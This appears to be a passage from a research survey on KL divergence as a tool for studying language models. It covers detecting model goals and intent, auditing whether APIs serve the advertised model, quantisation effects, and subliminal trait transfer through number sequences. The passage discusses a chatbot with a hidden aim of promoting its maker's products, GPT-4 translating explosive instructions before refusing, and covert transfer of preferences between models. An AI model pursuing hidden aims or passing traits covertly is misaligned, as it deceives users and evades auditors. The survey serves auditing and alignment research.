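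KL divergence doesn't reveal a goal that the model shares with its baseline. Suppose the original chatbot recommends its maker's products whenever it can. An exact copy has the same aim but a divergence of zero, while a version retrained to give impartial advice has a large divergence. Using the model's average output over contexts as the baseline doesn't solve this, because an aim that affects the output in the same way in every context is part of the average.

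### How relevant people find an answer

*Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse* (Warstadt and Agha, 2022) examines whether the amount of change predicts how relevant people find an answer, a simpler property than intent. Warstadt and Agha wrote 150 short dialogues, each with a situation, a yes-or-no question and an answer. Some participants judged how likely "yes" was before the answer, others judged how likely it was afterwards, and others rated how helpful the answer was. The researchers then computed KL(after ‖ before) and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1.

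| Question | Answer | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | KL score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is any cake left? | Three slices are left. | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Is anyone in the house? | I heard voices inside. | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Did Tony give Ethan a cookbook? | Tony recently asked for cookbook recommendations. | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| Is anyone in the house? | If two cars are in the driveway, someone is home. | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.89 |

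Participants found the answers about the cake and the cookbook equally helpful, although the divergence before rescaling was about 70 times as large for the cake answer. KL divergence systematically underrated answers that confirmed what people already suspected and answers that tell people how to find out, like the one about the driveway.

Across the dialogues, the KL score had a rank correlation of 0.37 with helpfulness. The correlation was 0.54 for the simple difference between the two probabilities and 0.57 for just the probability of "yes" after the answer. The last figure is probably inflated, because the researchers wrote every answer either to favour "yes" or to leave its probability unchanged.

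KL divergence had an advantage over the reduction in uncertainty, another common measure, which had a correlation of 0.34. The voices in the house made people less certain, so the reduction in uncertainty gives that answer a negative score, while KL divergence correctly gives it a high one.

The experiment concerns people's beliefs, not the aims of language models, so it is only indirect evidence about what a model intends. Still, it shows that an answer can serve its purpose well while changing the probabilities very little.

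### What a definition of intention adds

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in terms of the agent's reasons. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose each outcome had a one in a thousand chance without the fire. The fire makes both certain, so the divergence is 6.9 nats for each. But Bob would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, whereas he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the payment but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

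KL divergence leaves this out because it compares how likely the outcomes are with and without the fire. The definition depends on what Bob would do in situations that never arose, and measuring the actual probabilities can't reveal that.

Ward and colleagues turn the definition into a behavioural test, in which they guarantee the outcome by other means and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right kept running right even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running right. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. On levels with the coin at the far right, both agents can make the same moves, so the divergence between them could be close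 to zero.

In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It steered the conversation towards bananas, but stopped when the user had already said the word. It kept steering when the user said "apple" instead. Under the definition, it intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple".

Another case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives and lost interest once the user didn't need teaching. Ward and colleagues think the model may have recognised the instructions' purpose only when the user named the explosive. The name may instead have changed how the model weighed being helpful against being harmless.

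In such a test, KL divergence can measure how much the responses change when the outcome is guaranteed. But the extra sentence also changes the wording of the prompt, so the comparison needs a control like the paraphrases that Yang and colleagues used for edited medical questions. Someone must also check whether the answers differ in meaning, since a change in phrasing alone would raise the divergence.

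### From where to look to what the model is after

Despite these limits, divergence can still help an investigator decide where to look. The prompt that triggers the security flaw doesn't show up in the average, but it stands out when individual prompts are sorted by divergence, unless the answers to thousands of others have changed layout. A token-by-token comparison then shows where in the answer the models differ. In the mathematics experiments, most of the improvement came from the high-divergence positions, so this kind of search can find changes that matter.

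Reading the texts may then suggest a goal, but the investigator has to test it on new cases because different aims can produce the same answers. In emergent misalignment, for example, a narrowly bad model and a broadly bad one can behave identically on the training task. If the chatbot seems to favour a sponsor's phone, the investigator can tell it that a different company is now the sponsor. The chatbot should switch brands if it serves sponsors, but not if it has merely picked up a brand name.

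Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such tests can identify a goal objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or a full stomach, and every goal can be split into finer ones. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. This is a strong objection to claims about a system's one true goal but a weaker one to comparisons between named goals, since moving the coin did distinguish wanting the coin from wanting to reach the end of the level.

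A model may also fail to pursue a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from goal-directedness by testing each model on the parts of a task and calculating how well it could do on the full task. Their score is 0 for random performance and 1 if the model fully uses its abilities. Most of the eight models they tested scored below 1 on some tasks. When building towers from blocks of unknown height, for example, the models often took too few measurements, although most could estimate a height reasonably well when that was their only task.

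A model can also make wrong moves because it is mistaken about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through grids with walls to reach a goal square. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between its moves and the best possible ones increased with the size of the grid and the number of walls. The researchers then trained a small network to use the model's internal activations to reconstruct its map of the grid, including its own position, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this reconstructed map.

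That figure probably overstates how many errors came from an inaccurate map. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often tied for best, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. At every grid size, the real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did.

When Arghal and colleagues changed the grid by adding a key that opened nothing, 75% of the model's wrong moves went towards it. The instructions did not explain this tendency. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

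The researchers also tried to test whether the internal map causes the moves, by replacing the model's activations with activations from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them in a single layer had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain tokens. So it is still unclear whether the model uses the map that the small network reads.

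## Does the divergence show whether two models are the same?

Tests of a model's aims help customers only if those customers get the model that the investigators tested. Most customers reach a model through an API, a service that receives prompts over the internet and returns text, so they cannot see which model produced the text. Two models can be "the same" in at least three senses. They can have the same output distribution, share weights or an ancestor, or have the same character. KL divergence measures how much their output distributions differ and is much weaker evidence about ancestry and character.

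### How many responses it takes

Suppose a served model diverges from the original by 0.05 nats per response. An observer who knows both distributions gains an average of 0.05 nats of evidence per response, so reaching odds of 1,000 to 1, or 6.9 nats, takes about 138 responses. For small changes, the variance of the log ratio is about twice the divergence. The evidence after 138 responses therefore has a standard deviation of about 3.7 nats, and roughly half of such tests would fall short of 1,000 to 1.

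The number of responses needed is inversely proportional to the divergence. At 0.0005 nats, reaching the same odds takes 13,800 responses. A small enough difference would escape notice however many responses the observer collects, so no test can show that the divergence is exactly zero.

### Testing with samples alone

Customers usually see only the text. Long responses almost never repeat, so their frequencies can't be used to estimate KL divergence. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare how closely the responses resemble each other:

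1. Collect responses to the same prompts from the reference model and from the API.
2. For pairs of responses to the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same token.
3. Average this count over pairs from the reference model, pairs from the API, and mixed pairs. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
4. Shuffle the responses between the two groups many times. If few shuffles give as large a result, the distributions probably differ.

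In the café example, two orders from the local distribution match 96% of the time, two from the baseline match 38% of the time, and one from each match 49.5% of the time. Adding the first two rates and subtracting twice the third gives 0.96 + 0.38 − 0.99 = 0.35. Identical distributions would give zero, but with longer responses, different distributions can too. For example, if one café sells only hot tea and iced coffee, and another sells only iced tea and hot coffee, with each drink equally common, the result is zero because each word is equally common at its position in both cafés.

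In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, the test detected altered models with a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The models had been altered by lowering their numerical precision or by adding watermarks, which are statistical marks hidden in the text. When a model had been fine-tuned on code, the test also detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

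In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Some APIs also return log probabilities for the most likely tokens, which makes testing much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token, and compare the average log probabilities from two periods. On deliberately altered models, their method scored 0.915 and the test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin scored 0.670, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint instead of $146. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on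 OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. At the six providers with the most frequent changes, an endpoint changed 0.8 to 2.2 times a year on average. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), 8 of 53 endpoints changed persistently within 23 days.

Other audits test whether the served model is the advertised one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Of 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed a fingerprint check, which compares response patterns with those of known models. The endpoints came from three popular services, so the rate may not hold for other services.

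In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) found far fewer mismatches among 96 OpenRouter endpoints for open models. He asked for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" and calculated which of 94 known models was most likely to have given them. The result matched the advertised model at 92 endpoints. One of the four exceptions sold Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick, and its answers were 7 nats per question less likely under Llama's profile than under the best-matching one.

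This likelihood calculation also did better than choosing the model with the closest answer distribution, measured by Jensen–Shannon distance. With 40 answers, it identified the right model 92% of the time. The distance method did so 65% of the time, because one answer per question is too little to estimate a distribution.

Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers' endpoints for the same model. This test flagged 22 of the 96 as different, although 18 of those 22 still matched the advertised model best. One cause of the differences was that only some providers had the model reason before answering.

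*Ventor-QTest* (2026) used KL divergence to audit a model's official service and six third-party routes to the same model. The official service passed and all six routes failed. The estimated divergence was 0.57 on one route and 0.16 on another. The audit could not determine whether the cause was different weights, different numerical precision or the way the providers ran the model.

Tests can miss small changes to a model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three tests on 8-bit versions of a Gemma and a Mistral model, and none reliably detected the change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that equality testing detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, far below the median that Gao, Liang and Guestrin reported. It also found large differences between copies of the same model on different serving software,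 so a model that fails the test has not necessarily been substituted.

### Why zero is the wrong threshold

Even an honest provider does not reproduce the original distribution exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right and rounding after each addition gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. The order of additions inside a language model can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling.

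These tiny errors matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of positions with a common 16-bit number format. If rounding changes one token, the rest of the response can change too.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models under 12 combinations of hardware and settings, with the models always producing the most likely token. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across such configurations, and response lengths by up to 9,000 tokens, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

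A test for exact equality will reject honest providers if it uses enough data. If rounding causes a divergence of only 0.0001 nats per response, about 69,000 responses are enough to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against equality. A more useful threshold is how much copies of the same weights differ when run on several machines. An endpoint that diverges more than this deserves investigation.

### Compressed models

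Providers often save memory through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantisation schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy usually shifted by no more than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancel because models tend to be less certain of their wrong answers, so those answers change more easily. In a 4-bit version of Llama-2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong answers changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At those rates, if the original model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, quantisation would make 30 right answers wrong and change 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 became right, the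 model would gain 18 correct answers, so accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points despite 48 flips.

On MMLU, KL(original ‖ compressed) closely tracked the share of answers that changed (flips), with a rank correlation of 0.981, but it doesn't show whether those answers improved. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) therefore counts gains and losses separately.

The relationship is less dependable across different models and texts. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies with their 19 original models and counted a flip whenever the most likely next token changed. The flip rate was close to the total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. The flip rate also grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence, but the multiplier varied fourfold. At 0.01 nats per token, the measured multipliers would give a flip rate between 1.3% and 5.7%.

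Averaging causes much of this variation. If flips grow with the square root of the divergence at each token, 0.01 nats at every token produces ten times as many flips as 1 nat at one token in a hundred, although both average 0.01 nats per token.

Felicio compared compressed models across different originals and texts. Among pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, the model with more flips had the lower KL divergence from its original in 11% of cases and the lower total variation in 1%. However, two models flipped fewer tokens on code than total variation predicted.

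### Ancestry and unrelated data

Two models can have the same outputs but different weights. For example, reordering the units inside a neural network and rearranging their connections to match moves the weights but leaves every output unchanged. Training can also change weights much more than behaviour. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, found that, late in training, the squared distance travelled by the weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while a tenfold increase in steps raised the KL divergence only by a factor of about 1.6.

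Kishino and colleagues also estimated how far apart various pairs of models were on the same 10,000 texts.

| Pair of models | Typical divergence (bits per byte of text) |
|---|---|
| Same design, trained from different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Base model and fine-tuned version | 0.40 |
| Original and 8-bit version | 0.44 |
| Random pair of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pair across all model types | 2.2 |

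Separately trained models were closer to each other than many parent models were to their fine-tuned descendants. The table's rows use different models, and the estimates rely on the variance of log ratios, which is unreliable for large changes. At about four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is 1.2 nats per token. Most of Felicio's 8-bit models were far below that. Even with these limits, the table gives reason not to infer ancestry from a small divergence.

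The subliminal learning experiment seemed to offer a better test of whether two models are related. Cloud and colleagues reported it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is told to love cats, then writes sequences of numbers. Software discards any output that contains anything other than numbers. A student model trained on the remaining outputs sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

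In the original experiments, the preference passed mainly between models that shared a starting model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theoretical explanation that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. The divergence on number prompts would not reveal this effect, because a student could match the teacher's numbers with or without acquiring its animal preference.

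If such traits passed only between related models, a successful transfer would prove that the two models are related. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted the students that named the teacher's favourite animal more often than every control student did.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
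|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Same data order, different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared ancestry strengthened transfer but was not necessary for it. One student gained 61.1 points despite sharing neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher, so even strong transfer doesn't prove that two models are related. In all eight comparisons in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a separately trained Pythia student acquired the trait at least as well as one with the teacher's starting weights.

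Subliminal learning is often weak between unrelated model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on numbers from a Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in only a few percent.

A failed transfer doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. Nief and colleagues found that transfer depended on the training settings and usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) changed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on, though Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer when training all the weights of a Pythia model.

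Asking a model for its name is no more reliable. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen model that it was GPT and used its output to train a Gemma model. They removed all identity names from the data, but the Gemma model still ranked GPT as its most likely identity.

Similar answers can suggest that two models are related, but they don't prove it. Parikh compared 94 models and found that Palmyra X5, sold by the company Writer, and Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. One may derive from the other, but he points out that the match shows only that they answer alike.

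### Character, and the need for a criterion

People who say that an assistant is "still the same" often mean its character, which is how it tends to behave across situations. Prompts can change this greatly, as the optimist and pessimist personas did. In a measured example, Nief and colleagues trained versions of a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, using different system prompts, then asked for favourite animals. The table shows how often the answers mentioned wolves, averaged over several training runs.

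| System prompt in training | Tested as "ChatGPT" | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 97.9% | 0.9% | 13.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | 18.8% | 20.8% | 12.9% |

For the models in the top row, the results imply that changing only the prompt produces an average divergence of at least 4.5 nats per answer. Without a system prompt, the two sets of models mentioned wolves almost equally often, although other parts of their answers may have differed. In a simpler case, two unrelated models that both follow an instruction to answer only "yes" have almost no divergence. A single model diverges greatly from itself if one prompt tells it to say "yes" and another tells it to say "no".

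A threshold high enough to count one set of weights as the same model under every prompt would also count many different models as the same. A lower threshold would treat the same weights as many different models. Comparing each version only with the previous one doesn't help, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality and small updates can add up to a large change.

One view is that two models are the same if they behave the same way. Gao, Liang and Guestrin test whether two services have the same distribution over responses to a chosen set of prompts. Chauvin and colleagues extend this standard to all prompts. They do not distinguish between changes to weights, system prompts or hardware, because any systematic difference can break an application or make research impossible to reproduce. This view treats a network with reordered units as the same model, which seems right.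 But it also treats a model with an added hidden system prompt as a new model, and it would count a perfect imitation as the original.

The alternative is to judge identity by the weights. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues come close to this view when they ask whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. They argue that different behaviour alone doesn't establish a substitution. If a provider has substituted another model, safety tests run through its service may measure the wrong one. Matching weights are also evidence of how two models behave on untested prompts, provided they run in the same way. Under a strict version of this view, though, every quantised copy is a different model, even when its answers hardly change.

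Auditors can combine the two views by stating which differences they will tolerate. *API-TAIL* (2026) counts an endpoint as honest if it advertises 16-bit or 8-bit floating-point weights or states no precision, documents no added system prompt, and follows the requested temperature. Of its 36 endpoints, 26 qualified. The rule permits some rounding of the weights but excludes an endpoint that runs the original weights with a documented extra prompt.

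Someone interested in character would need a different rule, based on particular traits and situations. For example, a company that moves its assistant to new weights could check whether the assistant still admits mistakes and refuses to flatter users.
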